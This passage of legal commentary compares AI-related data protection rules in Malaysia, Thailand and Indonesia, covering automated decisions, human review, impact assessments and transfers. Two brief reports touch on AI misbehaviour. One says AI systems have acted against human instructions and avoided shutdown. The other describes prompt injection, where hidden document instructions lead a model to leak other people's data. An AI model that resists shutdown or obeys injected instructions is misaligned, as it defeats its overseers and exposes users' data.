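The draft guideline defined automated decision-making as making decisions by automated means "without any human involvement". Read literally, this would have let a company avoid the guideline by adding a trivial human step, such as having a clerk press a key. The final definition, as Rajah & Tann Asia gives it, largely closes that loophole by adding the words "wholly or partly automated means".

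The guideline's test of a significant effect is broad. A decision can meet it by changing someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, by having lasting effects, or by excluding the person or discriminating against them. Effects on prices also count, so the guideline may apply to a shop that personalises its discounts as well as to a bank that refuses loans.

Lawyers disagree about whether the guideline covers automated decisions made without AI. HHQ's *DPIA, ADMP and DPbD* (2026), a Malaysian law firm's article, reads it as covering only those made with AI. On that reading, the guideline would apply to a bank that rejected applicants because a model predicted they would default, but not to a bank that automatically rejected everyone below a fixed income. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) suggests that the guideline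 covers both. Its list of what a notice should contain includes the scope of AI use "if the organisation uses AI", a condition that would be unnecessary if the guideline covered only decisions made with AI. The Act's own duty to give notice applies whether or not AI is used.

The duty to give notice is the firmest part of the guideline. Section 7 requires the notice to be in both Malay and English. The Commissioner also expects the notice to describe how far the company uses AI and to be as extensive as reasonably practicable.

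Christopher & Lee Ong's *Public Consultation Papers Issued for Upcoming Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) describes three proposed rights: to refuse a solely automated decision, to receive information about it, and to ask for human review. A company could have denied the rights to refuse and to ask for human review, but not the right to information, if the processing was necessary for a contract or to comply with the law, or if the person had given explicit consent.

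These exceptions would have made the proposal much weaker than the GDPR. When a company relies on contract or consent, the GDPR keeps human intervention available, whereas the Malaysian draft would have removed the right to human review. A bank could have argued that it needed automated scoring to enter into a loan contract, and the rejected borrower would have had no right to a review. People therefore lost less than it first appears when the proposed rights disappeared.

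The final text keeps the exceptions, but they no longer limit any right to refuse. They are now circumstances in which a company may make automated decisions. One is consent, which need not be explicit unless the data are sensitive. Rajah & Tann Asia adds that a company must obtain consent for the processing even if one of the other two grounds applies.

The existing right to withdraw consent is all that remains of the right to refuse, and it is a poor substitute. An applicant who withdraws before the decision stops the company from processing her data, which may end her application unless the company is willing to assess it by hand. Withdrawing afterwards does not change the decision.

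Human review remains only in the guideline's advice on trained reviewers and on not making AI the sole factor in a decision. Companies may ignore this advice, so the Commissioner overstated its effect at the launch. The Star's *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use* (2026) quotes the Commissioner as saying that one of the guidelines "ensures that we retain human elements" where AI takes part in decisions.

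The Commissioner also seems to have dropped a proposal to count any use of AI, including the training of large language models, as automated decision-making. The final guideline covers AI whose processing of personal data involves automated decisions or profiling. This narrower scope is more sensible, because training a translation model on customers' letters, for example, involves no decisions about those customers. The Act's ordinary rules on consent and purpose still apply to such training.

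| Matter | Proposal of March 2025 | Guidelines of April 2026 | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about automated decisions | A right | Part of the written notice | Notice and Choice Principle, section 7 |
| Refusing an automated decision | A right, with three exceptions | Withdrawal of consent | The existing right to withdraw consent |
| Human review | A right, with the same exceptions | Advice to companies that use AI | None |
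| Impact assessment for automated decisions | Required above 10,000 people | Expected where the risk is high | None express; officers must support assessments |
| High risk remaining after an assessment | Report to the Commissioner | Report to senior management | None |

### Impact assessment and data protection by design

The Commissioner issued two companion guidelines on the same day. The one on impact assessments applies before a company starts a new processing operation. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Data Protection Impact Assessment* describes a two-stage test. A controller should carry out an assessment if it expects to process the data of more than 20,000 people, or the sensitive data (including financial data) of more than 10,000. For smaller projects, the data protection officer must judge whether the project is likely to pose a high risk.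 Relevant factors include innovative technology, tracking of people's behaviour, effects on children and high-risk automated decisions.

Many AI projects will therefore need an assessment regardless of their size. Law firms differ on whether every automated decision requires one. Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026) states that a company must complete an assessment before any automated decision-making or profiling, while HHQ thinks one is necessary only if the risk is high. A company that is unsure should do one anyway, since Rajah & Tann Asia describes this as best practice.

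A completed assessment is valid for two years, and the company should keep the records for at least two years after the processing ends. For AI, a change of model may matter more than the expiry date. If a supplier replaces the model six months after the assessment, the company should reassess the risks.

Under the 2025 proposal, a company would have had to report the findings to the Commissioner if the remaining risk was high. In the final version, the company reports them to its own senior management, who may accept the risk and proceed. This leaves the decision to stop a dangerous system with the managers who wanted it, and the Commissioner will often learn of the system only after someone complains.

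The guideline on data protection by design, which Rahmat Lim & Partners describe as voluntary, covers a system from its first design to its retirement. Companies following it should anticipate privacy risks, collect as little data as they can and give people practical control. For an AI project, this is most useful early on, when a developer can still leave home addresses out of the training data. The consultation paper had proposed banning the profiling of children and automated decisions about them, but a voluntary guideline can only advise against these practices.

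### Shortlisting job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain expects 8,000 applications a year for shop jobs. It buys software that scores each CV and rejects everyone below a cut-off without anyone reading the application.

The chain would be unwise to treat its hiring as outside the Act, even though hiring is not obviously a commercial transaction. The guideline's examples of significant decisions include denying someone a job, and Chambers treats employees' data as subject to the Act.

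The chain needs the applicants' consent and must tell them that software will score their CVs and may reject their applications. If it also wants to use old CVs to adjust the model, it should check whether the earlier applicants agreed to that. Some CVs will mention an illness or a religion, and the chain generally needs explicit consent to use these details. It could instead remove them before running the software.

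With 8,000 applicants, the project falls below both numerical thresholds for an impact assessment. It still needs one because the system can deny people work. HHQ's *Automated Decision-Making and Profiling under the PDPA* gives the example of recruitment software that treats a career break as a sign of unsuitability, even if the candidate was ill, studying or caring for a relative. If several employers use similar software, a candidate may be rejected repeatedly because of the same break.

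The assessment has five steps. First, the chain describes the system, including who supplies it and where the data go. Second, it considers whether it needs automated rejection or whether a simple ranking would save enough time. Third, it identifies the risks, rates the likelihood and impact of each from one to three, and multiplies the two ratings. The career-break problem might score three on both, giving the maximum of nine. Fourth, the chain addresses the risks, perhaps by removing employment gaps from the model and having a manager read a sample of the rejected CVs. Fifth, it assesses the risk that remains.

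The supplier is a processor if it only runs the software on the chain's behalf. According to Linklaters' *Data Protected Malaysia*, the Security Principle is the only one of the Act's seven principles that binds processors. The chain therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to help with the assessment. HHQ suggests asking the supplier about data flows, storage locations, subcontractors, audit logs and deletion. If the supplier hosts the system abroad, the answers will also help the chain with the transfer test.

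If the system rejects the woman who cared for her father, she can ask for access to her data and have errors corrected. This would help if the software had misread a date and recorded her three years away from work as thirteen. If the dates are right, she has few other options. The Act lets people object to processing that causes substantial and unwarranted damage or distress, but Meor Kamal Azhar (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Recruitment Process*, argues that this right does not extend to recruitment. Even if it did, she would be objecting after the chain had rejected her.

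She can complain to the Commissioner if the notice failed to mention automated rejection. If the notice was accurate, the chain has probably done what the Act requires, even if nobody ever looks at her application.

### Whether a guideline can create a right

Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines are binding. Christopher & Lee Ong pointed out in 2025 that the amended Act does not expressly mention impact assessments, data protection by design or automated decisions, which left the status of the guidelines unclear. Hogan Lovells describes the final guidelines as not legally binding, but expects the Commissioner to use them when assessing compliance. HHQ, however, calls the impact assessment a legal obligation.

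Hogan Lovells' view is more convincing. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Department adopted data protection impact assessment guideline* records that the Commissioner issued the guideline under section 48(g) of the Act. Section 48 lists the Commissioner's functions, which include enforcing the Act and supervising compliance with it. The Commissioner can supervise compliance only with duties that Parliament has already imposed.

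The guidance on notices is based on a statutory duty in section 7, and the breach guideline on one in the amended Act, but there is no such duty for human review. The closest is perhaps the Data Integrity Principle, which requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate and not misleading. The Commissioner could argue that an employer who never checks an AI system's inferences about people has failed to take such steps. That might lead to better checks on the system, but it would not entitle an individual applicant to have a person reconsider her case.

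A requirement for human review could also come from a standard or a contract. Christopher & Lee Ong describe the Commissioner's standards as mandatory and enforceable, although a standard also needs a basis in the Act. A company could promise human review in its terms, though the companies most willing to do so are probably those whose customers need it least. If the company broke that promise, a customer might sue for breach of contract, which Chambers notes is still possible when a claim under the Act is not.

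The proposed rights could still have been useful in the guideline, because many companies follow a regulator's guidance without asking whether it binds them, and some would have set up a review process. But a rejected applicant could not have enforced her right to a review against an unwilling company. Parliament will have to enact the right if Malaysia wants people to have it.

### The AI Governance Bill

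The planned AI Governance Bill could do so, although the government has mostly presented it as a safety law. For now, Malaysia's general AI policy rests on the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which the government issued in 2024. They set out seven principles, one of which is privacy and security, and encourage developers to protect personal data throughout a system's life. Chambers notes that they have no legal effect.

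The Bill would make some of this soft law binding. The Star reported that the Bill would require testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. The supermarket's software is an obvious candidate, but much depends on how the Bill defines high risk. If the definition covers hiring, the chain might have to test the software for unfair rejections before using it, which the Act does not require.

Some of the risks that concern the government have little to do with personal data. According to Astro Awani, Gobind cited reports by the American AI company Anthropic when he told parliament about AI systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down. An agent that prevents its own shutdown may not process any personal data, so a data protection statute cannot reliably address the problem. Gobind also said the Bill would focus on impersonation and on false information that is hard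 to detect or trace to anyone responsible. Malaysia has already acted against one chatbot, Grok, without an AI statute.

The Bill's incident reporting would cover failures that breach notification does not. The supermarket must report a leak of its applicants' CVs if the leak is serious enough, but it has no duty to report a faulty update that rejects every applicant over fifty. Under the Bill, the faulty update could become a reportable incident. According to Xinhua, the government would use the reports to find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, and would link incident reporting to existing channels in each sector. The health ministry, for example, would help with cases involving mental health.

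The government is also developing an AI code of ethics, a platform for standards and a technical initiative called MY-AISafe, which together are meant to provide guidance and safety testing. A planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute would sit under AI Malaysia, the government's AI body. It would research and test AI systems, develop evaluation methods and draft safety standards for different sectors. Gobind's description does not include a power to demand access to a company's model or to keep an unsafe one off the market. Without such a power in the Bill, the institute would depend on companies' cooperation or on other regulators to act on its findings.

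## Thailand: a GDPR-style law applied to AI through guidance

Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act 2019 follows the GDPR more closely than Singapore's or Malaysia's statute does, but it has no equivalent of Article 22 on automated decisions. A Thai bank may let software reject a loan application, and the Act gives the applicant no right to refuse an automated decision or to have a person reconsider it. In February 2026 the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Committee, proposed in a draft guideline that banks should have people oversee such rejections, but the guideline would not be binding even in its final form.

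### Lawful bases, transfers and automated decisions

Section 24 of the Act bars a controller from collecting personal data without consent, with exceptions for contracts, legal duties, public tasks, emergencies, research and statistics. A controller may also collect data without consent for its own legitimate interests or those of a third party, unless the person's fundamental rights outweigh them.

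An AI developer that lacks consent to use personal data will usually try to rely on legitimate interests. The argument is strong for a bank that trains a fraud detector on its customers' payment data, since the customers benefit too. It is weaker if the bank uses the same data to train a model of shopping habits and sells the model to retailers.

The legitimate interests exception does not cover sensitive data, which under section 26 includes biometric data and data about health, religion, political opinions, criminal records and trade union membership. A controller needs explicit consent to collect such data unless a narrower exception applies. A hospital group that wants to build a commercial diagnostic tool from its scans would therefore have to get its patients' explicit consent or fit the work within an exception such as the one for scientific research.

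Section 21 also requires a controller to use data only for the purpose it announced when it collected the data, unless it obtains fresh consent or the Act or another law permits the new use. The regulator seems to interpret this rule strictly. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Takeaways from Thailand's Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator's examples of violations included hospitals that had used data collected for medical care to send patients birthday cards. Training a model on the same records would be much further from the original purpose.

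Sections 28 and 29 govern cross-border transfers, and two notifications in force since March 2024 supply the detail. Section 28 allows transfers to a country with adequate protection, and adequacy depends on the country's law and whether an authority enforces it. Otherwise, the company can rely on an exception, such as consent from a person who knows the destination's protection is inadequate. Section 29 lets companies in the same group use binding corporate rules approved by the regulator. Other exporters can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, as long as people can still enforce their rights.

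The notifications do not treat merely carrying or storing data as a transfer if no outsider has access to the data. This exception may cover a company that keeps locked backups on a server in Singapore, but it probably does not cover one that sends prompts to a model there, because the provider has to process the prompts to answer them.

The Act's closest provision to a rule on automated decisions is the right to object in section 32. This right covers processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, so it would largely not apply to a bank that bases its credit scoring on a contract. A successful objection stops the processing but does not entitle the borrower to a new decision.

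### The draft AI guidelines of February 2026

The Committee released its draft guidelines on AI on 17 February 2026 and took comments for eight days. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Feedback on Draft Data Protection Guidelines for AI* (2026), the guidelines apply the Act's duties to an AI system from design through retirement.

As in Singapore, an insurer that uses another firm's model to sort claims is the controller, and the model's provider is normally a processor unless it trains on the claims for its own purposes. The draft tells clients to prohibit such training by contract unless they have authorised it. The contract should also cover deleting model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and vector databases, which store text in a form a model can search. Otherwise, the provider could return all the files but keep what its model had learned from them.

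The insurer has the same responsibility if it downloads an open-source model and runs it itself. It must then assess where the model came from, including whether the developer trained it on unlawfully collected data. Few insurers could establish that, since many developers disclose little about their training data, but an insurer can choose a developer that discloses more and keep a record of the choice.

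The draft asks companies to choose an appropriate lawful basis for training and avoid blanket consent. A company that wants to use old data for a new purpose must notify people again, but it can do so by making an updated privacy notice available, which hardly anyone will reread. The update should be enough only where the company has a ground other than consent, because section 21 otherwise requires it to ask for consent.

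Under the draft, high-risk uses should have an impact assessment, starting at the design stage, although the Act does not expressly require one. Examples of such uses include automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale training on sensitive data, systematic monitoring of behaviour in public places, and generative AI that can produce defamatory or misleading content about people. Practically every general-purpose chatbot can produce such content, so the last example would cover many ordinary products if the final version keeps it.

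The draft's advice on human oversight varies by sector. Lenders must be able to explain their credit scores and have people oversee rejections. Employers should audit recruitment software for bias, but the draft does not seem to require the same human involvement for rejected job applicants as for rejected borrowers. In medicine, a doctor must make the final decision when it affects the patient's life.

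The draft's security section advises companies to log interactions, input data, model versions and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). Investigators could use these logs to work out why a chatbot disclosed a customer's address, but the logs would also contain that address and whatever other customers had typed. The draft reduces this risk somewhat by limiting each person's access to what their job requires. It also tells companies to prohibit staff from entering personal data into public AI tools.

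If a model leaks personal data, the company may have to report it as a breach. A leak could happen, for example, through prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in a document that the model reads to make it reveal other people's data. Contracts with AI vendors should provide for a joint response and require the vendor to hand over logs.

Under the draft, a company that receives an erasure request should remove the person's data from caches and fine-tuning datasets as well as its main database. It should also remove the data from trained models where this is technically feasible, and use other safeguards where it is not. When someone objects to an output, a person should intervene. This is the closest the draft comes to a general right of review, but it is part of the right to have inaccurate data corrected. It would therefore help a borrower whom the model had confused with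 someone else more than one whose data were accurate.

No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In May, the Committee was still collecting comments from UNICEF on how the draft treats children, according to Thairath Online. In July, its chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, said the AI guidance would come out later in the year (Galvez, 2026, *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*).

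The Committee has been drafting other guidance at the same time. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand’s Public Consultation on Proposed PDPA Guidelines* (2026) describes six further drafts from April, on subjects including lawful bases, marketing and surveillance cameras. Another draft, presented in July, covers companies' records of their processing, which Tilleke & Gibbins note would have to list every outside recipient and cross-border transfer, with the destination country. A company would then need to find out which AI services its departments use and where those services run.

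### The TH-AI Passport dispute

The government's own AI programme became a test of these rules in August 2026. TH-AI Passport offers a year's access to commercial AI models, with training in how to use them, to up to five million Thais aged 15 or over. Thairath Online's *TH-Ai Passport Thai Language Issues* (2026) reports that the platform has more than 30 models. Early users get "Pro-level" models for 30 days, then must complete training and earn at least 100 points a month to keep them.

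The programme was already controversial because of its price. Bangkok Post's *Ministry backs down in B1.6bn AI controversy* (2026) reports that the original contract committed the government to a fixed 1.6 billion baht, and that in June the digital ministry promised to renegotiate it so that the government would pay based on actual use. Registration opened on 19 August, and 1.13 million people signed up in just over two days. About 100,000 people used the service on its first day, 31 August.

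The argument about data began in May, when the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, said domestic data centres would host all user data, as The Nation reported. In August, critics cited the terms of reference, which set out what the contractor must deliver. They read clause 2.2 as requiring the contractor to store and process data only in Thailand. Yet some of the models belong to foreign companies, which would have to receive users' prompts to answer them.

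The ministry replied that the critics had misread the clause. According to Post Today's *ไขความจริง TH-AI Passport โต้ข่าวนำข้อมูลคนไทยส่งออกนอกประเทศ* (2026), the clause only "promotes" storage and processing in Thailand. The ministry still said that all personal data, learning records and usage data would stay in the country. Thairath Online's *Ministry of Digital Economy Confirms TH-AI Passport Data Collection and Processing* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that the platform screens prompts, images and audio, and masks personal or sensitive details before anything goes to a foreign provider. The providers may not train on the material or use it for any other purpose, and they do not keep it after processing.

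This reply is consistent only if the masked prompts are no longer personal data. MLex's *Thailand says TH-AI Passport data to stay in-country under privacy laws* (2026) reports that the ministry promised to anonymise them, which is much harder than masking. A filter can delete a name or an identity number, but a man who writes that he runs the only pharmacy in his district and has just learned he has diabetes has identified himself without giving either. A voice recording is even harder to anonymise while keeping it useful.

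Tamthee Sukchotirat, an expert in government technology, pointed out to Thairath Online that the programme's privacy policy classifies prompts as personal data, and argued that this contradicts the ministry's claim. The policy might mean prompts before masking, so the contradiction is not quite proven. The ministry still has to show that the filter works, including how often it misses something.

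The Act does not require the programme to process data in Thailand. If a prompt still identifies someone, the transfer rules apply. The ministry could satisfy them if the destination's protection is adequate or if the ministry's contracts with the AI companies contain suitable safeguards. The bans on training and retention would be a good part of such a contract, but Thai users would also need a way to enforce their rights. Relying on consent instead would be awkward, because the ministry told the public that the data were staying in Thailand and would now have to tell users that their data were going to a country with inadequate protection.

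Local storage would also leave several problems unsolved. Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that Udomthipok Phraikaset, who sits on a subcommittee of Thailand's consumer council, examined the terms of reference and objected to using a single consent for everything, because checking that an applicant is Thai and analysing how she uses AI are different activities that may need different lawful bases. The applicant may have little objection to the first, but if she has to accept both to get the service, her consent to the second means little.

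The terms also require the platform to detect misuse and analyse the behaviour of individual users. Udomthipok asked who could see the results and how a user could challenge a suspension based on a risk assessment. If the platform suspended people automatically, they would have no right to human review. The consumer council's expert wanted the government to complete an impact assessment before launch, which the draft guidelines would probably also have called for.

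Some of the data will also concern people who never signed up. A teacher might upload her pupils' essays, or a son might describe his mother's illness. The Act's exemption for personal and household activities probably covers the son, but it does not cover the organisation running the platform. Health data normally require the explicit consent of the person they concern, and the mother does not give hers when her son accepts a consent screen.

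Tamthee would prefer the government to run models inside Thailand, perhaps by improving those it has already developed or by arranging with other governments to host newer ones. This would remove most of the transfer problem, but the operator could still profile users, who would probably get weaker models than the foreign companies' own services offer.

### Complaints and fines

The regulator's complaints centre had recorded 2,672 complaints by January 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The most common complaints were about collecting more data than necessary, and about collecting, using or disclosing data without a lawful basis. These are also the main issues when a company trains AI on its customers' records.

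The fines are mostly for weak security, late notice of breaches, and failure to appoint a data protection officer or keep the required records and contracts. This is understandable, since a missing document is easier to prove than an unlawful purpose. But the fines give AI developers little idea of how the regulator would judge a claim of legitimate interests, or how much it would fine them if it rejected the claim.

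Individual fines have ranged from tens of thousands of baht to several million. They totalled more than 21.5 million baht by June 2026, according to a press release from the regulator on the Thai news site RYT9. The regulator has fined public bodies as well as companies. It had also checked or advised more than 590,000 organisations, according to the same release, so its work evidently consists mostly of advice.

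The regulator can also stop an activity. According to the CDP Institute, it stopped World, a digital identity project, from scanning irises. For a developer, an order to stop using a dataset could cost far more than any fine so far.

### The proposed amendment

A bill to amend the Act was open for comment from 16 July to 15 August 2026. The People's Party, not the regulator, proposed it, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Proposes Significant Amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) lists three key changes, none of which concerns automated decisions or transfers.

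The largest change would make consent one of seven equal lawful bases. The other six resemble the exceptions already in section 24, so the practical effect for AI would be modest. Companies might stop asking for consent they don't need. A developer that relies on legitimate interests would no longer be claiming an exception to a prohibition, but it would still have to show that people's rights do not outweigh its interests.

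The bill would also define "government agency" and extend the Act's exemption for certain state functions, such as national security, to anti-corruption work. The anti-corruption commission could then use AI to look for suspicious patterns in officials' finances without following the Act. That may help it catch corrupt officials, but any official the model wrongly flagged would lose the right to see and correct the data behind the suspicion.

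The regulator is preparing amendments of its own. The issues include the place of consent among the lawful bases, the form of explicit consent and the scope of sensitive data, according to a review on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. The first consultation has ended, and a revised draft comes next.

### The draft AI act

The draft AI act from the Electronic Transactions Development Agency would go beyond data protection. It would ban AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. For other systems, a royal decree could require operators to notify the regulator, register the system or obtain a licence.

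The duties of human control and fairness would apply to high-risk systems. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, these are systems that a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Lending and hiring are not on that list. The rejected borrower might therefore get more from the draft data guidelines than from the AI act, even though only the act would be binding.

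The draft AI act would make those responsible for AI-related damage jointly liable, even if they acted without intent or negligence. They could escape liability only by showing force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, or compliance with an official order. Section 77 of the data protection Act already has a similar rule, with much the same defences, for damage caused by a breach of that Act. The draft would extend this approach to harm that involves no personal data, such as a faulty control system cutting off a factory's power.

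Strict liability makes sense for AI because a victim can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model. Under joint liability, the victim also doesn't have to work out whether the developer or the deployer caused the damage. However, these rules disadvantage small deployers. A clinic that followed every instruction could have to pay for a defect it could not have found, and careful testing is not a defence. The clinic could try to recover the money from the developer, but a large foreign developer may have excluded this in its contract.

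The draft would also have affected the TH-AI Passport dispute. Under it, a new national committee could prescribe contract terms on data processing and security for AI services supplied to government agencies, and could require services of national importance to process their data in Thailand. Clear terms would have prevented the argument over the word "promotes", but a strict rule might also have kept the best foreign models off the platform.

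| Matter | Data protection Act (in force) | Draft AI guidelines, February 2026 | Draft AI act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | No right to review of automated decisions | Oversight of loan rejections; doctors decide where a patient's life is affected | Human control of high-risk systems |
| Logs | Records of processing activities | Interactions, inputs, system prompts and model versions | Operational logs of high-risk systems for at least six months |
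| Processing abroad | Permitted on conditions | Record disclosures to AI providers | A committee could require processing in Thailand for some services |
| Compensation without proof of fault | For damage caused by breaches of the Act | None | For AI-related damage |

Administrative fines would range from one to five million baht. The regulator would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. These requirements would protect companies against hasty decisions, but they could delay action against a system that was already causing harm.

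The draft is still a long way from becoming law. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) lists the status of 39 bills that the cabinet had approved by 20 October. Five were then undergoing legal review after approval in principle, the stage where a newly approved bill would normally be, and the AI act was not among them. In mid-November the agency was still promoting the draft and planning a sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI governance, according to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

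### Whether existing law is enough

Thienchai told Galvez that organisations should not wait for an AI statute, because the data protection Act already provides an enforceable framework for AI that processes personal data. Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the securities regulator, goes further. Post Today reported in September 2026 that Pachara opposes rushing into strict European-style legislation and prefers Singapore's flexible guidance. Pachara argues that existing law can deal with immediate problems such as voice-cloning scams and hiring discrimination, and that a statute might define AI too broadly and burden harmless systems, or too narrowly and miss dangerous ones.

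The definition problem is manageable because a statute can attach most of its duties to particular uses. The Thai draft does this by leaving the list of high-risk systems to royal decree, which also makes the list easy to change.

The case for a statute rests partly on the limits of guidance. The Nation's *AI compliance and innovation* reports that Thailand issued AI ethics guidelines for government agencies in 2019 and guidelines for the private sector in 2023. In The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, Sak Segkhoonthod, an adviser to the agency behind the draft act, argued that the country now needs a law to manage AI's effects.

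Thienchai's position is convincing for training data, transfers and logs, where the Act already has binding rules and the regulator mainly needs to explain them and enforce them more often. It is much less convincing for failures that involve no personal data, such as the power cut, because the draft AI act would add rules for these that no data guideline could.

The rejected borrower has no right to a review under the data protection Act, and the guidelines cannot create one. A future AI statute might not classify her bank's software as high-risk. The simplest remedy would be to add a section to the data protection Act giving her that right. A bill amending part of the Act is already before Parliament, which could add the right there without waiting for an AI statute.

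## Indonesia: a statutory right to object to automated decisions

Article 10 of Indonesia's Law 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection gives a person the right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences for her or affects her significantly. The statutes of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand lack this right. The wording of Article 10 is close to Article 22 of the GDPR, and Conflict of Laws' *Cross Border Personal Data Transfers* notes that many of the Law's basic elements follow the European model. The Law took effect in October 2022, but four years later Indonesia still had not set up the agency that is supposed to enforce it.

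### Training data and three-day deadlines

Article 20 lists six lawful bases: explicit consent, a contract, a legal duty, the person's vital interests, a public task and other legitimate interests. None has priority, so a company can rely on legitimate interests to train a fraud detector. In Thailand, where consent is the general rule, it would have to claim an exception.

The Law calls sensitive data "specific" data. This category covers health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data, but not religion, which the Law treats as ordinary data. ABNR's *Law of the Republic of Indonesia Number 27 of 2022* (2022), a law firm's bilingual edition, shows no separate lawful bases for sensitive data, although children's data require a parent's or guardian's consent. An Indonesian hospital building a commercial diagnostic tool from adults' scans could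 therefore at least argue that it had a legitimate interest, whereas a Thai hospital would normally need explicit consent. The Indonesian hospital would still have to check the rules on medical confidentiality.

Reusing old records to train an AI model is harder, because the official notes to Article 27 require the controller to have set an explicit purpose when it collected the data, and few companies that signed up customers in 2019 mentioned AI training. A company that relies on consent must tell people before it changes the purpose, but telling them does not amount to obtaining their consent to the new purpose.

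Consent must be written or recorded. One challenger asked the Constitutional Court to recognise consent only if given with a certified electronic signature, which would have made consent very difficult to collect through an ordinary app. The Court rejected the request as legally unreasonable, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*.

When someone withdraws consent, the controller has 72 hours to stop processing her data, which is too little time to retrain a large model. The Law does not mention trained models, so a developer would have to argue that the finished model no longer processes her data. The controller also has 72 hours to respond to a request for access, and must provide the record of how it processed the data. If a lender logs its model's inputs and scores, that record probably includes the log entries about the customer.

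### Article 10 and cash transfers

Article 10 would have an obvious use in the government's plan to let AI decide which poor households receive cash transfers. If the system estimated each household's income from government registers and stopped payments to those above a threshold, it could cut off a woman who sells fried snacks because her brother registered his new motorcycle in her name.

Losing the payment almost certainly counts as a significant effect. It is less clear whether the effect is significant if the system only puts her on a waiting list or selects her for a home visit before the next payment. The Law does not define "significant" or specify whether it depends on the sum or on the household's circumstances. A three-week delay may seem minor to an official, but she might have to borrow money for food.

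The word "solely" causes more difficulty. If a village official visits her, sees that she has no motorcycle and can restore the payment, the decision is not solely automated. But the official might approve four hundred names in an afternoon without seeing the reasons. On a literal reading, Article 10 would not apply there either, because a person took part. Malaysia's guideline avoids this problem by including partly automated decisions. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An Indonesian court could read Article 10 the same way but does not have to.

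Article 10 also leaves open what happens after she objects. It does not require the ministry to give reasons, have a person reconsider the case or resume payments while her objection is pending. But it is stronger than the GDPR in one respect, because it has no exception for decisions based on a contract or consent. A bank could not dismiss a borrower's objection by pointing out that she had agreed to automated scoring.

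The Law leaves further detail to a government regulation. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, reports that this regulation covers automated decisions and takes effect on 16 January 2027.

Article 15 is a bigger problem for the snack seller. It removes the right to object where the public interest in running the state requires it, and the official notes give social security as an example. She could argue that cash transfers are social assistance, which Indonesian officials usually distinguish from social security, but this is unlikely to succeed because the notes only give examples. She could also argue that the exemption applies only where the government is carrying out a statute, and make the ministry identify one, but it probably could.

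Article 50 similarly lifts the duties to give people access to their data and to correct errors. She formally keeps her rights to access and correction, since Article 15 does not mention them, but the ministry would have no matching duty to respond. The statute thus gives her less protection against the government than it gives a borrower against a bank.

| Provision | Private lender | Government cash transfers | Administrative sanction for a breach |
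|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to automated decisions (Article 10) | Applies | Probably excluded by Article 15 | None listed |
| Accuracy and verification (Article 29) | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| Correction and access (Articles 30 and 32) | Applies | Probably excluded by Article 50 | Yes |
| Impact assessment (Article 34) | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| Transfers abroad (Article 56) | Applies | Applies | Yes |

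The duty of accuracy may help her most. Article 29 requires a controller to verify personal data, and neither exemption covers this duty. A ministry that stopped payments based on an estimated income, without checking the estimate, could be accused of failing to verify the data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's incomes, would have had the same weakness.

The ministry would also need an impact assessment, which Article 34 requires for processing with a high potential risk. The cash transfer system would involve at least five of the seven kinds of processing the article lists: significant automated decisions, sensitive data, large-scale processing, systematic scoring, and matching or combining datasets. The word "solely" does not appear in this article, so the ministry could not avoid the assessment by having officials approve the results.

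Combining datasets will become easier. Khalisha (2026) reports in *Government targets two-month deadline for integrated data rules* that Indonesia passed a law on integrated government data on 6 October 2026 and that the government was working on rules to combine data from many institutions. Better data could prevent some wrongful refusals, but one wrong entry about a motorcycle could also spread to every programme that uses the shared data.

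A data protection officer inside the ministry should notice such problems. Article 53 requires a controller to appoint one if it processes data for public services, monitors people on a large scale "and" handles sensitive data on a large scale. A literal reading would excuse most organisations, because all three conditions would have to be met. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia considered one condition enough, partly because the consequences of high-risk processing, including automated decisions, call for stricter supervision.

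### Three steps for sending data abroad

Under Article 56, an Indonesian lender that sends customers' messages to a foreign company's model must first establish whether the recipient's country protects personal data at least as well as Indonesia does. If the country does not, the lender must ensure that adequate and binding safeguards apply, for instance through a contract. The lender may ask its customers for consent only if neither condition can be met.

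The first step concerns the country where the recipient is domiciled. If an American company processes the messages in Singapore, the wording of Article 56 would still require the lender to consider American law. This is simpler than tracing each request through several data centres, but the lender would learn little about what the authorities in Singapore could do with the data.

Putting consent last is sensible because customers can rarely judge foreign law and any of them could later withdraw consent, giving the lender three days to stop processing their data. Most companies will therefore depend on contracts, at least until Indonesia decides which countries have adequate data protection.

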